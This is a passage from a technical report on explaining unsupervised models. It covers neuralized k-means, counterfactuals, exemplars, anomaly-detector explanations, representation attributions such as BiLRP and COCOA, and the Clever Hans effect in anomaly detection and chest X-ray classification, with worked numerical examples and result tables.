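Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) introduced neuralization in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*. The method rewrites k-means as a neural network that LRP can explain, without retraining or changing any cluster assignments.

Take two clusters with centres at (0,0) and (4,1), and the point (1,3). Its squared distances from the centres are $1 + 9 = 10$ and $9 + 4 = 13$, so it joins the first cluster by a margin of 3. As with the shop's customer and her wine, the margin splits up by feature:

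| | Squared distance to centre 2 | Squared distance to centre 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| Feature 2 | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Total | 13 | 10 | +3 |

Feature 1 is the reason the point is in the first cluster, while feature 2 counts against it.

To turn this into a network, Kauffmann and colleagues use the fact that the squares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ cancel when one squared distance is subtracted from the other. The margin of cluster $c$ over a rival $k$ is then a weighted sum plus a constant, which a single neuron can compute:

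$$h_k = 2(\mu_c - \mu_k)\cdot x + \|\mu_k\|^2 - \|\mu_c\|^2$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_k$ are the two centres. In the example, $h = -8x_1 - 2x_2 + 17$, which is 3 at the point (1,3).

The attributions still depend on the baseline. The simplest LRP rule in the paper treats the constant as one more input, so it would give −8 to feature 1, −6 to feature 2 and 17 to the constant, which also add up to 3. Feature 1 counts against the first cluster here because this rule compares the point with the origin, which in this example is the first centre. Moving from there to the point along either feature reduces the margin. The contributions of +8 and −5 instead compare the point with (2, 0.5), halfway between the centres, where the margin is zero. That baseline suits the question of why the point is in one cluster and not the other. Kauffmann and colleagues note that the origin can be far from the data,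 and they describe other rules with closer reference points.

With more than two clusters, a point has to beat every rival. The network has one neuron for each of them and combines the margins into a single score:

$$f_c = -\log \sum_{k \ne c} e^{-\beta h_k}$$

The smallest margin dominates this score, more so as $\beta$ grows. LRP passes the score back to the other clusters in proportion to $e^{-\beta h_k}$, so most of it goes to the closest one. Suppose a third cluster is centred at (0,7). The point's squared distance from it is 17, which gives a margin of 7, all of it from feature 2. With $\beta = 1$, the score is 2.98, and about 98% of it goes to the comparison with the second cluster. If each margin is split by feature as before, feature 1 receives 7.81 and feature 2 receives −4.83.

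The comparisons with individual clusters can be more informative than their total. Feature 2 counts in favour of assigning the point to the second cluster but against assigning it to the third. Kauffmann and colleagues made such separate comparisons for handwritten digits. In one explanation of a "3", the top of the digit distinguished it from a "5".

Neuralization also works for two extensions of k-means. Kernel k-means can find curved clusters, though the first layer of its network grows with the square of the number of examples per cluster. Deep k-means clusters the representations inside a neural network, and LRP can extend the explanation back through that network to the pixels. The paper leaves hierarchical and density-based algorithms to future work.

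In a test on handwritten digits, Kauffmann and colleagues replaced pixels in order of their relevance and measured how fast the cluster score fell. Their method did better than two gradient methods that need little computation, but worse than two that need more, including a form of integrated gradients. The latter two had an advantage because they used the same reference point as the test. The researchers fixed the clusters to match the ten digits, so the test did not cover groups that an algorithm finds on its own.

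### Counterfactuals and typical members

A counterfactual shows which change would move a point to another cluster. In the example with three clusters, raising feature 1 from 1 to just above 1.375 moves the point to the second cluster, and raising feature 2 from 3 to just above 3.5 moves it to the third. With many features, a computer has to search for such changes.

Spagnol and colleagues adapted BayCon, a search method developed for classifiers. BayCon gives each candidate three scores, for how few features have changed, how close the candidate is to the original and whether it has reached the target, and multiplies them. For a classifier, the third score is either 1 or 0, so it doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to the target. Spagnol and colleagues replaced it with a soft score that rises gradually as a candidate approaches the target. For k-means, this score depends on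 the distance to the target cluster's centre. For HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, it is the probability of belonging to the target cluster.

They also designed a soft score that works for clustering algorithms in general. To compute it, they select typical and atypical members of each cluster (20% of the points in the main experiments) and train a classifier on them. The classifier's probability for the target cluster then guides the search. This brings back the problem with classifiers, since the search may follow a boundary that the clustering does not have.

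The researchers picked ten points for each combination of data set and algorithm, and ran the search three times for each. The table shows how often it found at least one counterfactual:

| Data and algorithm | Yes-or-no score | General soft score | Soft score for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, k-means | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| Biodeg, k-means | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wine, k-means | 77% | 90% | 100% |
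| Customer, HDBSCAN | 63% | 100% | 77% |
| Churn, HDBSCAN | 57% | 67% | 80% |
| Wine, HDBSCAN | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Both soft scores did at least as well as the yes-or-no score everywhere, but with only ten points per row, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The counterfactuals found may also not be useful, and Spagnol and colleagues name the lack of a user study as a limitation. If the shop runs the clustering again, the groups may also have moved by the time a customer who follows the advice has changed her shopping.

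A cluster can also be explained with exemplars, which show what kind of cases it contains. *Explainable Clustering via Exemplars* (Davidson, Livanos and colleagues, 2022) defines an exemplar as a member of the cluster that represents all the members within a chosen distance $\epsilon$. If six customers sit at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale and $\epsilon$ is 1, the customers at 1 and 4 represent all six. A smaller $\epsilon$ requires more exemplars, but each is closer to the customers it represents.

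Explaining a cluster by exemplars differs from showing only the member nearest its centre, because a varied cluster may need several exemplars that are far apart. Davidson and colleagues give the example of photographs of Jacques Chirac, the former French president, who looked very different in his forties and in his sixties. Finding the smallest set of exemplars is computationally hard even for a single cluster, so they use approximate algorithms that form the clusters and choose the exemplars at the same time. When the number of exemplars is fixed, one of these algorithms chooses exemplars that represent at least about 63% as many points as the best possible choice would.

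Exemplars work when the features have no names, as in the image experiments with SpEx, because the reader can look at the photographs without having to interpret the features. But the reader still has to guess what the photographs have in common, and two readers may guess differently.

### Important features and the patterns they form

An explanation can identify the right features and still miss what distinguishes a cluster. For example, a group of patients may have unremarkable levels of each of two substances in the blood, but one level rises whenever the other falls. *Beyond Feature Importance* (Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues, 2026) tests whether common methods can find patterns like this.

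They created 120 artificial data sets, each representing one finished cluster with 500 members and between 10 and 100 features. They planted a pattern in two to four features and changed 80% of the members to fit it. With advice from medical experts, they chose patterns such as high values, low values, correlations and "switches", in which about half of the members have high values and the rest have low ones. They tried PCA, LIME and a random forest, which is a classifier made of many decision trees. They measured a feature's importance in the forest by shuffling its values and seeing how much worse the forest performed.

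For PCA and the forest, they calculated the share of the planted features that came out at the top of the ranking. Each figure is an average over ten data sets:

| Pattern | Random forest | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Two positively correlated features | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Two high features | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Two low features | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Three high features | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Three low features | 1.00 | 0.27 |
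| Two high and two low features | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The forest found most of the planted features for every pattern, but often by a narrow margin. With two high and two low features, the average gap in importance between the least important planted feature and the most important other feature was 0.0012. An analyst who didn't know there were four planted features could not have told where to cut off the importance ranking.

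PCA did well on correlations and badly on low values. It is odd that PCA did worse on low values than on high ones, because negating a feature only changes the sign of its loading. If the low patterns had been mirror images of the high ones, PCA should have done about equally well on both. The difference may therefore come from how the researchers generated the data or ranked the loadings, so it is weak evidence that PCA has trouble with low values in general.

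LIME's top rules also contained planted features, but each rule, such as "V1 is at most −0.19", covered a single feature and so could not express that two features rise together. Connor and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods reliably recovers whole patterns. The study used no real data and did not include threshold trees, neuralization, counterfactuals or exemplars. But it shows that a good feature ranking, the usual result of explaining a classifier, can still leave the analyst to do most of the interpretation.

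### Choosing an explanation

A threshold tree is a good choice when the features are few and have names, and when the shop is willing to move some customers to other groups so that its staff can apply the rules by hand. Hu and colleagues point out that flat rules, such as "over 40 with an income below £30,000", are more direct than a tree because the reader doesn't have to follow a path. If the groups must stay as they are and come from k-means or one of its extensions, neuralization explains the actual assignments. For other algorithms, a classifier may be the only way to get feature attributions, and anyone who uses one should report how often it agrees with the clustering. Counterfactuals suit people who want to change their group, provided they can change the features. Exemplars suit images and texts.

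All of these methods can make an arbitrary grouping look well founded. Suppose a shop's customers spend between £0 and £100 a month, spread evenly. With two clusters, k-means divides them at £50, and a tree with the rule "under £50" reproduces the groups exactly. But there is no gap at £50, and a customer who spends £49 is more like one who spends £51 than one who spends £5. If the shop had asked for four clusters, it would have got equally neat rules, with thresholds at £25, £50 and £75. Both explanations describe their clusters accurately, but neither shows that the shop has two or four distinct kinds of customer.

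Kauffmann and colleagues come close to drawing this kind of conclusion. They clustered messages from 20 mailing lists, and the clusters matched the lists poorly, with a purity of 45%. They then examined two messages from different lists in the same cluster. The explanations highlighted "evidence" in both, along with related words such as "court" and "warrant". The researchers took this pair and a similar one about vehicles as support for the clusters.

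This is a fair point, because a legal topic can come up on several mailing lists, and low purity only shows that the clusters differ from the lists. But the algorithm grouped the messages by the average meaning of their words, so we should expect two messages from the same cluster to contain related words. Two pairs of messages are also weak evidence about the rest of the collection. A stronger test would mix these explanations with explanations of a deliberately poor clustering and check whether readers could tell them apart.

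## How can anomaly scores and learned representations be explained?

Anomaly detectors usually return a single score, so an attribution method can start from that score. A learned representation has many unnamed dimensions, so researchers first have to combine their values into one number worth explaining.

### Reconstruction errors

An autoencoder trained mostly on normal data rebuilds normal examples well and unusual ones badly. Its total error can therefore serve as an anomaly score:

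$$L = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the true value of feature $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ is the rebuilt value. The sum shows which features the network rebuilt badly, but not why. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) selects the features with the largest errors, enough to cover about 80% of the total error. It then uses Kernel SHAP to explain how the other features led to each rebuilt value.

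In one example, a healthy man of 30 is prescribed a large amount of painkillers, which the autoencoder reconstructs as almost nothing. His age, his lack of illnesses and a prescription five days earlier all push the reconstructed amount down, away from the true amount, so they contribute to the anomaly. A recent car accident pushes it up, partly offsetting them. A doctor who sees the accident in the explanation may decide that the prescription is reasonable.

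Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which the fifth feature is normally the sum of the first two. They created anomalies by replacing that sum with a random number. Suppose $x_1 = 0.35$, $x_2 = 0.24$ and $x_5 = 0.90$. An autoencoder with the sum rule built in reconstructs $x_5$ as 0.59. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ average 0.5 each, the average reconstruction is 1.00. SHAP explains why this one is lower by assigning −0.15 to $x_1$ and −0.26 to $x_2$.

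A user could also explain the total error, here $(x_5 - x_1 - x_2)^2 = 0.0961$. With every feature's average as the baseline, the Shapley values are 0.0465 for $x_1$, 0.0806 for $x_2$ and −0.0310 for $x_5$. The tampered feature, $x_5$, gets a negative value because 0.90 is closer to $x_1 + x_2 = 0.59$ than its average of 1.00 is. Antwarg and colleagues also explained the total error and found that the features with the highest SHAP values were mostly those with the largest errors, but this example shows that this is not always the case.

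In the test with built-in rules, the method found the expected features for all but seven of 5,000 anomalies. The seven exceptions disappeared when SHAP used a larger sample of data to fill in absent features. In a second test, the autoencoder had to learn the rules itself, and the method found the right features every time. Both tests used simple, exact rules, which real data rarely follow.

The researchers also gave experts at a car manufacturer explanations of the 114 most unusual warranty claims out of 15,000. The four experts they interviewed said the explanations helped, especially with complicated claims. But the study had no comparison group that saw only the reconstruction errors, so we cannot tell how much SHAP added.

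### Rules and distances

A one-class SVM adapts the support vector machine to data without labels. It compares a point $x$ with selected training points $u_j$, called support vectors, and flags $x$ as an anomaly if the weighted sum of the similarities is below a threshold $\rho$:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j K(u_j, x) < \rho$$

*Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins, 2019) turns this decision into rules such as "a payment is normal if it is between £5 and £80 and takes place between 8 am and 10 pm". One of its methods groups the normal points and draws a box around each group. If a box also contains an anomaly, the method splits the points into more groups and draws new boxes. The sides of each final box are the limits in its rule. The rules also provide counterfactuals. For example, a payment of £300 at noon would have been normal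 if it had been £80.

Barbado and colleagues require rules with 100% precision, meaning that no rule for normal points covers a point that the model flagged. But this holds only for the points used to make the rules. Suppose the model classifies everything within a distance of 1 from the origin as normal, and the normal points are (0.9, 0), (−0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0, −0.9). The smallest box around them also covers (0.8, 0.8), which the model would flag because it is 1.13 from the origin. Barbado and colleagues propose checking the rules on further points and call the result "stability", though it measures what is called faithfulness in this report.

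Barbado and colleagues describe an earlier, distance-based method that rewrites the one-class SVM as a neural network, much as neuralization does for k-means. For an anomaly, the network takes a minimum over the distances to the support vectors. A backward pass then divides the score among the support vectors or the input features.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let the score be a soft minimum of the squared distances:

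$$s(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{-\|x - u_j\|^2}$$

Take the point (5, 3) and two support vectors at (1, 2) and (2, 6). The squared distances are 17 and 18, which gives a score of 16.69. Each support vector receives a share in proportion to $e^{-\|x-u_j\|^2}$ and passes it on to the features in proportion to their part of the squared distance:

| Support vector | Share of the score | To feature 1 | To feature 2 |
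|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 12.20 | 11.48 | 0.72 |
| (2, 6) | 4.49 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Total | 16.69 | 13.73 | 2.96 |

The point is unusual mainly because of feature 1. A support vector much further away would receive almost none of the score, so the explanation compares the anomaly with the most similar cases the model has seen rather than with the average of the data. This suits data with several kinds of normal case. For example, if a lorry's brakes are worn compared with those of other lorries, the explanation should point to the brakes, even if the lorry also weighs far more than the average vehicle.

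### Building the explanation into the detector

The methods so far explain a finished detector, whereas ProtoX-AD (Sánchez-Ferrera, Wetzer and colleagues, 2026) has the explanation built in. It detects unusual time series, such as a day of water flow through a district's pipes. The designers choose several ways to alter a normal series, such as multiplying the flow to imitate a leak, and train a network to recognise which alteration, if any, was applied to a series. If the network classifies a new, unaltered series as altered, the series is probably an anomaly.

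The network classifies a series by its distances to learned prototypes, which are typical representations of each alteration. A decoder turns these prototypes back into curves people can look at, and the curve of the nearest prototype is the explanation. For example, a user might see that a day's flow resembles a severe leak.

The table shows the AUROC, which is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal series. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison without prototypes uses the hand-designed alterations.

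| Data | ProtoX-AD, hand-designed alterations | Same approach without prototypes | ProtoX-AD, learned alterations | Best of three simple detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curves | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.0% | 91.8% |
| Yearly temperatures, GISTEMP | 99.6% | 99.5% | 83.9% | 91.2% |
| Yearly temperatures, GCAG | 91.5% | 97.5% | 56.6% | 86.7% |
| Water flow, top 10% as anomalies | 98.8% | 97.5% | 47.9% | 98.8% |

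The prototypes lowered accuracy only on the GCAG temperatures. Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues conclude that explainability does not inherently make detection worse, and these results support that for hand-designed alterations. When a network learned the alterations from normal data instead, detection on the water data fell to the level of guessing. Many of the prototypes also became noisy curves with no recognisable meaning.

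The hand-designed alterations contain a lot of information about the anomalies. In the temperature data, a year counts as an anomaly if its average is more than 0.25 degrees from the reference level, and the alterations shift a normal year's average up or down. The designers never label a year as anomalous, but the alterations give the network examples of what anomalies look like. The names of the explanations, such as a slightly warm or a very cold year, also come from the alterations. On the water data, simple detectors did just as well without this information, though they do not identify the kind of anomaly.

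The researchers measured explanation quality by how closely the displayed curve matched the series. With three prototypes per class on the water data in the table, the average error was 0.35 for ProtoX-AD and 0.44 for KMEx, which adds prototypes to a finished detector. A close match makes an explanation easier to recognise but does not make it faithful. ProtoX-AD's explanation is more likely to be faithful because the method uses the prototypes to classify, but the classification depends on the distances to all the prototypes and the user sees only the nearest one.

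### Turning a representation into one number

For representations, Crabbé and van der Schaar begin with a classifier. A user could explain every class, not only the most likely one, and weight each explanation by the probability of that class. If the attribution method is linear, so the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations, the user can add up the weighted outputs and explain the total once.

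They do the same with the axes of a representation, using the value on each axis as its weight. For an encoder $f$ and an input $x$, this gives the number

$$g(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde{x})$$

The input $x$ stays fixed, while $\tilde{x}$ stands for the altered versions that the attribution method evaluates. The inner product $g$ is large when the representation of $\tilde{x}$ is long and points in a similar direction to that of $x$. $g$ is the wrapper mentioned earlier, and methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can be used unchanged to explain it.

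Take the encoder $f(x) = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_1)$ and the input $(1, 2)$, whose representation is $(3, 1)$. Then

$$g(\tilde{x}) = 3(\tilde{x}_1 + \tilde{x}_2) + 1\cdot\tilde{x}_1 = 4\tilde{x}_1 + 3\tilde{x}_2$$

With a baseline of zero, feature 1 gets $4 \times 1 = 4$ and feature 2 gets $3 \times 2 = 6$. They add up to 10, the squared length of $(3, 1)$. For any attribution method that satisfies completeness, the attributions sum to the squared length of the representation minus the baseline value of $g$.

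The wrapper also removes the problem of arbitrary axes. In the earlier example, rotating the axes of the representation $(x_1, x_2)$ by 45 degrees changed the explanation of each axis at the input $(1,1)$. Rotation does not change the inner product, so the original and rotated representations both give $g(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x}_1 + \tilde{x}_2$ and assign 1 to each feature.

But the inner product has to be meaningful for the model in question. Subtracting 1 from the second axis of the example encoder leaves all distances between representations unchanged, so k-means would form the same clusters. Yet the representation of $(1, 2)$ becomes $(3, 0)$, and the attributions change from 4 and 6 to 3 and 6 because the second axis is now zero and no longer contributes. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the weights by noting that zero often means an inactive neuron. This justification fails if zero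 is just another position on the axis.

### Testing the wrapper

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the wrapper on encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeats and small photographs. They set the features with the highest attributions to baseline values and measured how far the representation moved. It moved much further than when they did the same to random features, and integrated gradients did best on all three encoders. This shows that the wrapper finds features that matter to the representation as a whole, but it does not identify what those features represent.

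They also adapted two ways of finding influential training examples. The first, influence functions, uses the loss from unsupervised training but considers only changes in the encoder's weights, leaving out the discarded decoder. The second finds the training examples with the most similar representations. It needs no loss, so it also works for contrastive learning, where the loss compares pairs of examples and influence functions have no obvious extension.

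With these tools, the researchers compared networks trained on the same digits for different tasks. Three autoencoders learned to copy images, remove noise or fill in missing parts, and a fourth network learned to classify the digits. The table shows how strongly their explanations correlated, where 1 means a perfect match:

| Networks compared | Important pixels | Important training examples |
|---|---|---|
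| Two of the autoencoders | 0.31 to 0.39 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| An autoencoder and the classifier | 0.32 to 0.44 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

For pixels, training with labels made no more difference than switching between unsupervised tasks. For training examples, the researchers consider the classifier more distinctive, but the gap of 0.03 to 0.06 is only weak evidence because the standard deviations between runs range from 0.01 to 0.04. Their tables also give no correlation for two networks trained on the same task, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks and how much from chance in training.

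The wrapper mixes axes that might have been meaningful on their own. Disentangled autoencoders are supposed to have such axes, for example one for a shape's position and another for its size. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 of these autoencoders on each of two image collections and computed a map of important pixels for each axis. The maps were hard to interpret, and an axis could depend on quite different pixels in two similar images.

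Stronger pressure to disentangle the axes did not reliably make their maps more distinct. As the pressure grew, the correlation between the maps fell slightly on handwritten digits (rank correlation −0.15) but rose on simple shapes (0.43). The researchers explain that a network can find both the position and the size of a shape from its edges, so two axes with different meanings may use the same pixels.

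They conclude that the wrapper loses no interpretable information by adding up the maps. This is reasonable for maps of important pixels, but the axes could still have meaning. A user could move along one axis, decode the result and see the shape grow, which no such map would show.

### Why two inputs are similar

The wrapper compares an input with itself, but search engines and many clustering algorithms compare different inputs. A user may want to know why two photographs received a high similarity score. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP to explain such scores. The method divides the inner product of two representations among pairs of features, one from each input. For photographs of two birds, the explanation may be that the eyes of one match the eyes of the other.

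BiLRP runs LRP on each axis $f_m$ of the representation, once for each input. It multiplies every attribution for the first input by every attribution for the second and adds up the results over the $h$ axes:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \mathrm{LRP}(f_m, x) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(f_m, x')$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the table of all these products, and $x'$ is here the second input. Take the same encoder as before and compare $(1, 2)$ with $(2, 1)$. Their representations are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$, so the similarity is $9 + 2 = 11$. On the first axis, LRP gives the features 1 and 2 for the first input, and 2 and 1 for the second. On the second axis, it gives 1 and 0, and 2 and 0. The products add up to:

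| | Feature 1 of (2, 1) | Feature 2 of (2, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 of (1, 2) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Feature 2 of (1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 11 |

If the user compares $(1, 2)$ with itself instead, the rows add up to 4 and 6, the same values the wrapper gave. So for this linear encoder, BiLRP adds detail to the wrapper's explanation by showing which feature of the other input each contribution depends on.

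The entries add up exactly to the similarity score only if the network has no constant terms. The wrapper has no such restriction, but its attributions do not show which parts of two inputs match.

BiLRP's results are large because they cover pairs of pixels, and two images of 128 by 128 pixels have about 268 million pairs. To reduce this number, Eberle and colleagues grouped the pixels into patches of 8 by 8, which leaves 65,536 pairs of patches. They also used a random projection to reduce a large image network's representation to 100 axes, so that BiLRP needed only 100 LRP passes per image.

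To test BiLRP, the researchers trained a network to count the positions at which two sequences of six digits match. A correct explanation should link only the matching digits. BiLRP came closer to this than three simpler methods did, although the researchers chose an LRP setting that worked well on this task.

They argue that the network and a program that counts matches should have the same explanation because their outputs are the same. This is an odd assumption for a method based on LRP, which can give different attributions for two networks with identical outputs. The network may have learned to count differently, in which case a faithful account of its internal steps might look wrong in this test. The result is therefore better evidence that BiLRP finds the relevant features than that it follows the network's calculation.

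Later work applied the same idea to text. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes BiLRP for text encoders and a closely related method, integrated Jacobians. Both compute attributions for each axis and multiply them in the same way, but integrated Jacobians use integrated gradients instead of LRP. With a baseline of zero, integrated Jacobians would produce the same table for the linear encoder above.

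### Comparing an input with chosen examples

*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains an input's representation by comparing it with sets of examples, because measuring its similarity to itself can be too vague and to one other input too narrow. The user chooses a set of examples of interest, called the corpus, and a second set to compare it with, called the foil. The method, COCOA, can then show, for example, what makes an image similar to dogs and not to cats.

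COCOA explains the average similarity to the corpus $C$ minus the average similarity to the foil $F$:

$$\gamma(\tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s(\tilde{x}, c) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F} s(\tilde{x}, v)$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two representations divided by the product of their lengths. It compares only directions, so a longer representation does not get a higher score.

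Suppose the corpus has the representation $(0, 1)$ and the foil $(1, 0)$. For the input $(1, 2)$, with the representation $(3, 1)$, the score is $(1 - 3)/\sqrt{10} = -0.63$, so the input is closer to the foil. Setting feature 1 to zero lowers the score to −1, while setting feature 2 to zero raises it to 0. Feature 1 therefore makes the input more similar to the corpus, and feature 2 makes it less similar. The wrapper gave feature 2 the larger positive value because it measures something different about the same representation.

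Lin and colleagues tested COCOA by starting from a blurred image and restoring its pixels in the order of their attributions. They recorded the probability that a classifier using the representation gave to the corpus class, averaged over the whole process. A higher number means that the explanation identified pixels typical of that class. These results use RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image:

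| Images and corpus | Similarity to the image itself | COCOA | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, corpus of the same class | 0.630 | 0.663 | 0.329 |
| Small photographs, corpus of another class | 0.039 | 0.107 | 0.070 |
| X-rays, corpus of the same class | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.624 |
| X-rays, corpus of another class | 0.330 | 0.590 | 0.406 |

Explaining an image's similarity to itself works nearly as well as COCOA for the photographs when the corpus comes from the image's own class, but it does worse than a random order when the corpus comes from another class. This is expected, because the pixels that make a picture of a dog resemble itself should not make it resemble a cat. COCOA did better because only it had information about the corpus's class.

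The advantage can be too small to matter. On a larger collection of photographs with a corpus from another class, COCOA's figure stayed below 0.002 with every attribution method. It still beat the random order, but the images contained almost nothing that the classifier assigned to the other class.

A corpus can be small, since results were similar with any size from 20 examples up. With CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space, a caption can replace the examples. Using the caption "This is a photo of a" followed by a word, the method could highlight either the bicycle or the car in the same picture. Unsupervised outputs have no names, so the user has to supply them through a few labelled examples or a caption.

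Lin and colleagues acknowledge that COCOA cannot explain a corpus that the model has learned nothing about. The formula still returns a number in that case, and the attribution method still produces a map. They suggest first checking whether the representation contains information about the corpus.

### How the choice of number determines the answer

Every attribution in this section explains a number that someone has chosen. The encoder $f(x) = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_1)$ and the input $(1, 2)$ show how much depends on that choice:

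| Number explained | Question | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis alone | Why is this axis at 3? | 1 | 2 |
| Second axis alone | Why is this axis at 1? | 1 | 0 |
| Inner product with itself | What produces this representation as a whole? | 4 | 6 |
| Inner product with $f(2, 1)$ | Why is the input similar to (2, 1)? | 5 | 6 |
| Corpus minus foil | Why is it closer to one set than to the other? | +0.37 | −0.63 |

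The last row gives the effect of removing each feature separately, because cosine similarity is undefined when both are zero. All five rows describe the encoder correctly, and a map of important pixels would look equally convincing for any of them, so a reader needs to know which number the map explains.

The freedom to choose the corpus and foil also makes it easy for researchers to fool themselves. A researcher who expects a model to recognise dogs by their faces could try several corpora and foils until the map highlights a face. That map might faithfully explain the number computed from the last corpus and foil tried, yet still give a misleading impression of the model. Choosing the corpus and foil before looking at any maps, and reporting both, would guard against this.

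## Does explaining unsupervised models reveal faults that ordinary testing misses?

Researchers usually test a model by running it on new examples and counting its mistakes. The newsgroup classifier scored 94% on such a test, although it relied on the word "Posting". A model that gives the right output for the wrong reason shows the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended gestures. Most known cases involve supervised models. A group in Berlin looked for the effect in unsupervised ones, first in anomaly detectors and later in learned representations.

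### Three anomaly detectors

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) compares three anomaly detectors on two image collections in which the anomalous pixels are known: distorted handwritten digits and MVTec, which contains photographs of industrial products with and without defects. The three detectors are an autoencoder, a "deep" detector that uses the features of an image classifier, and a kernel density estimator, which takes a soft minimum of the squared distances to normal images.

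They explained the anomaly scores with a form of LRP and calculated

$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{detection accuracy} - \text{explanation accuracy}$$

Detection accuracy is the AUROC, and explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the explanation and the map of truly anomalous pixels, both as percentages. The deep detector had the highest score, 76.0, on toothbrushes, where its AUROC was 96.4% but its cosine similarity was only 20.4%.

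However, a detector can get a high Clever Hans score even when it relies on the right part of the image. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels and the explanation is spread evenly over only 25 of them. The cosine similarity is 0.5, so even a perfect detector would score 50. Individual images are more convincing evidence of a fault. One bottle had a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's anomaly score came mainly from fine details near the edge.

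Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues blame the structure of the detectors more than the data. In images with thousands of pixels, the distances from a new image $x$ to the normal images $u_j$ are all similar, so the soft minimum behaves much like an average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \|x - u_j\|^2 = \|x - \bar{u}\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average normal image, so the kernel density estimator roughly compares each new image with that average. Normal wood grain also differs from the average, and in one image it outweighed the small holes that were the real defect. More training images would not solve this.

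The researchers also averaged the three detectors' scores. This combination detected slightly fewer defects than the deep detector but had a lower Clever Hans score. The researchers expected it to work better on new kinds of data but did not test this.

### Noise in industrial inspection

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) did change the data. It tested a detector called D2Neighbors on five MVTec categories. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, but the figures here come from the preprint. D2Neighbors also takes a soft minimum of squared distances to normal images, and its average F1 score (the F-score described earlier) was 0.92.

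LRP attributed most of the anomaly scores to the real defects but some to the background. To find out why, the researchers rewrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. This leaves the detector's output unchanged but lets LRP divide it among the patterns.

If a normal image has two pixels, (0, 0), and a new image has (3, 1), the squared distance between them is 10. The new pixels average 2 and each differs from that average by 1, so the coarse part of the image contributes $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ to this distance and the fine part contributes $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. In the real photographs, the fine part included wood grain and the individual bristles of a toothbrush.

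The researchers had shrunk the photographs with a crude method that preserves such noise, then switched to a better one that smooths neighbouring pixels. In the example, smoothing turns (3, 1) into (2, 2) and lowers the score from 10 to 8. If the detector raises an alarm at 9, it now misses the defect. After the switch, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%.

The repair blurs all images, in training and in use, to remove the fine noise before it reaches the detector. The table gives average F1 scores, including those for versions of D2Neighbors that sum absolute differences or fourth powers instead of squares. PatchCore is a more advanced detector that compares small image patches using a neural network's features.

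| Detector | Crude resizing | Better resizing | Crude resizing, with blur | Better resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squares | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The three versions of D2Neighbors support the explanation. If a defect changes one pixel by 3 and noise changes another by 1, the defect counts 3 times as much as the noise in the version that uses absolute differences, 9 times as much in the one that uses squares and 81 times as much in the one that uses fourth powers. The versions that give noise less weight also lose less performance when the noise disappears.

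The drop may still overstate the damage. Smoothing lowers the anomaly scores of all images, so a factory could probably catch some of the missed defects by lowering its alarm threshold. The researchers also chose the five categories because D2Neighbors did well on them. That choice makes sense when looking for right answers reached for the wrong reasons, but it means the results don't show how common the fault is.

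### Text on chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues also simulated the shortage of X-rays of infected patients early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They combined 2,597 older images without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a GitHub collection of 342 positive and 193 negative images. They used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and captions, to turn the images into representations, then trained a linear classifier on these.

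The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative test images. It correctly classified all 45 negative images from the NIH but misclassified 10 of the 25 negative images from GitHub (40%). On the GitHub images alone, its accuracy was 75.2%. Because the GitHub sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is wide, from about 23% to 59%.

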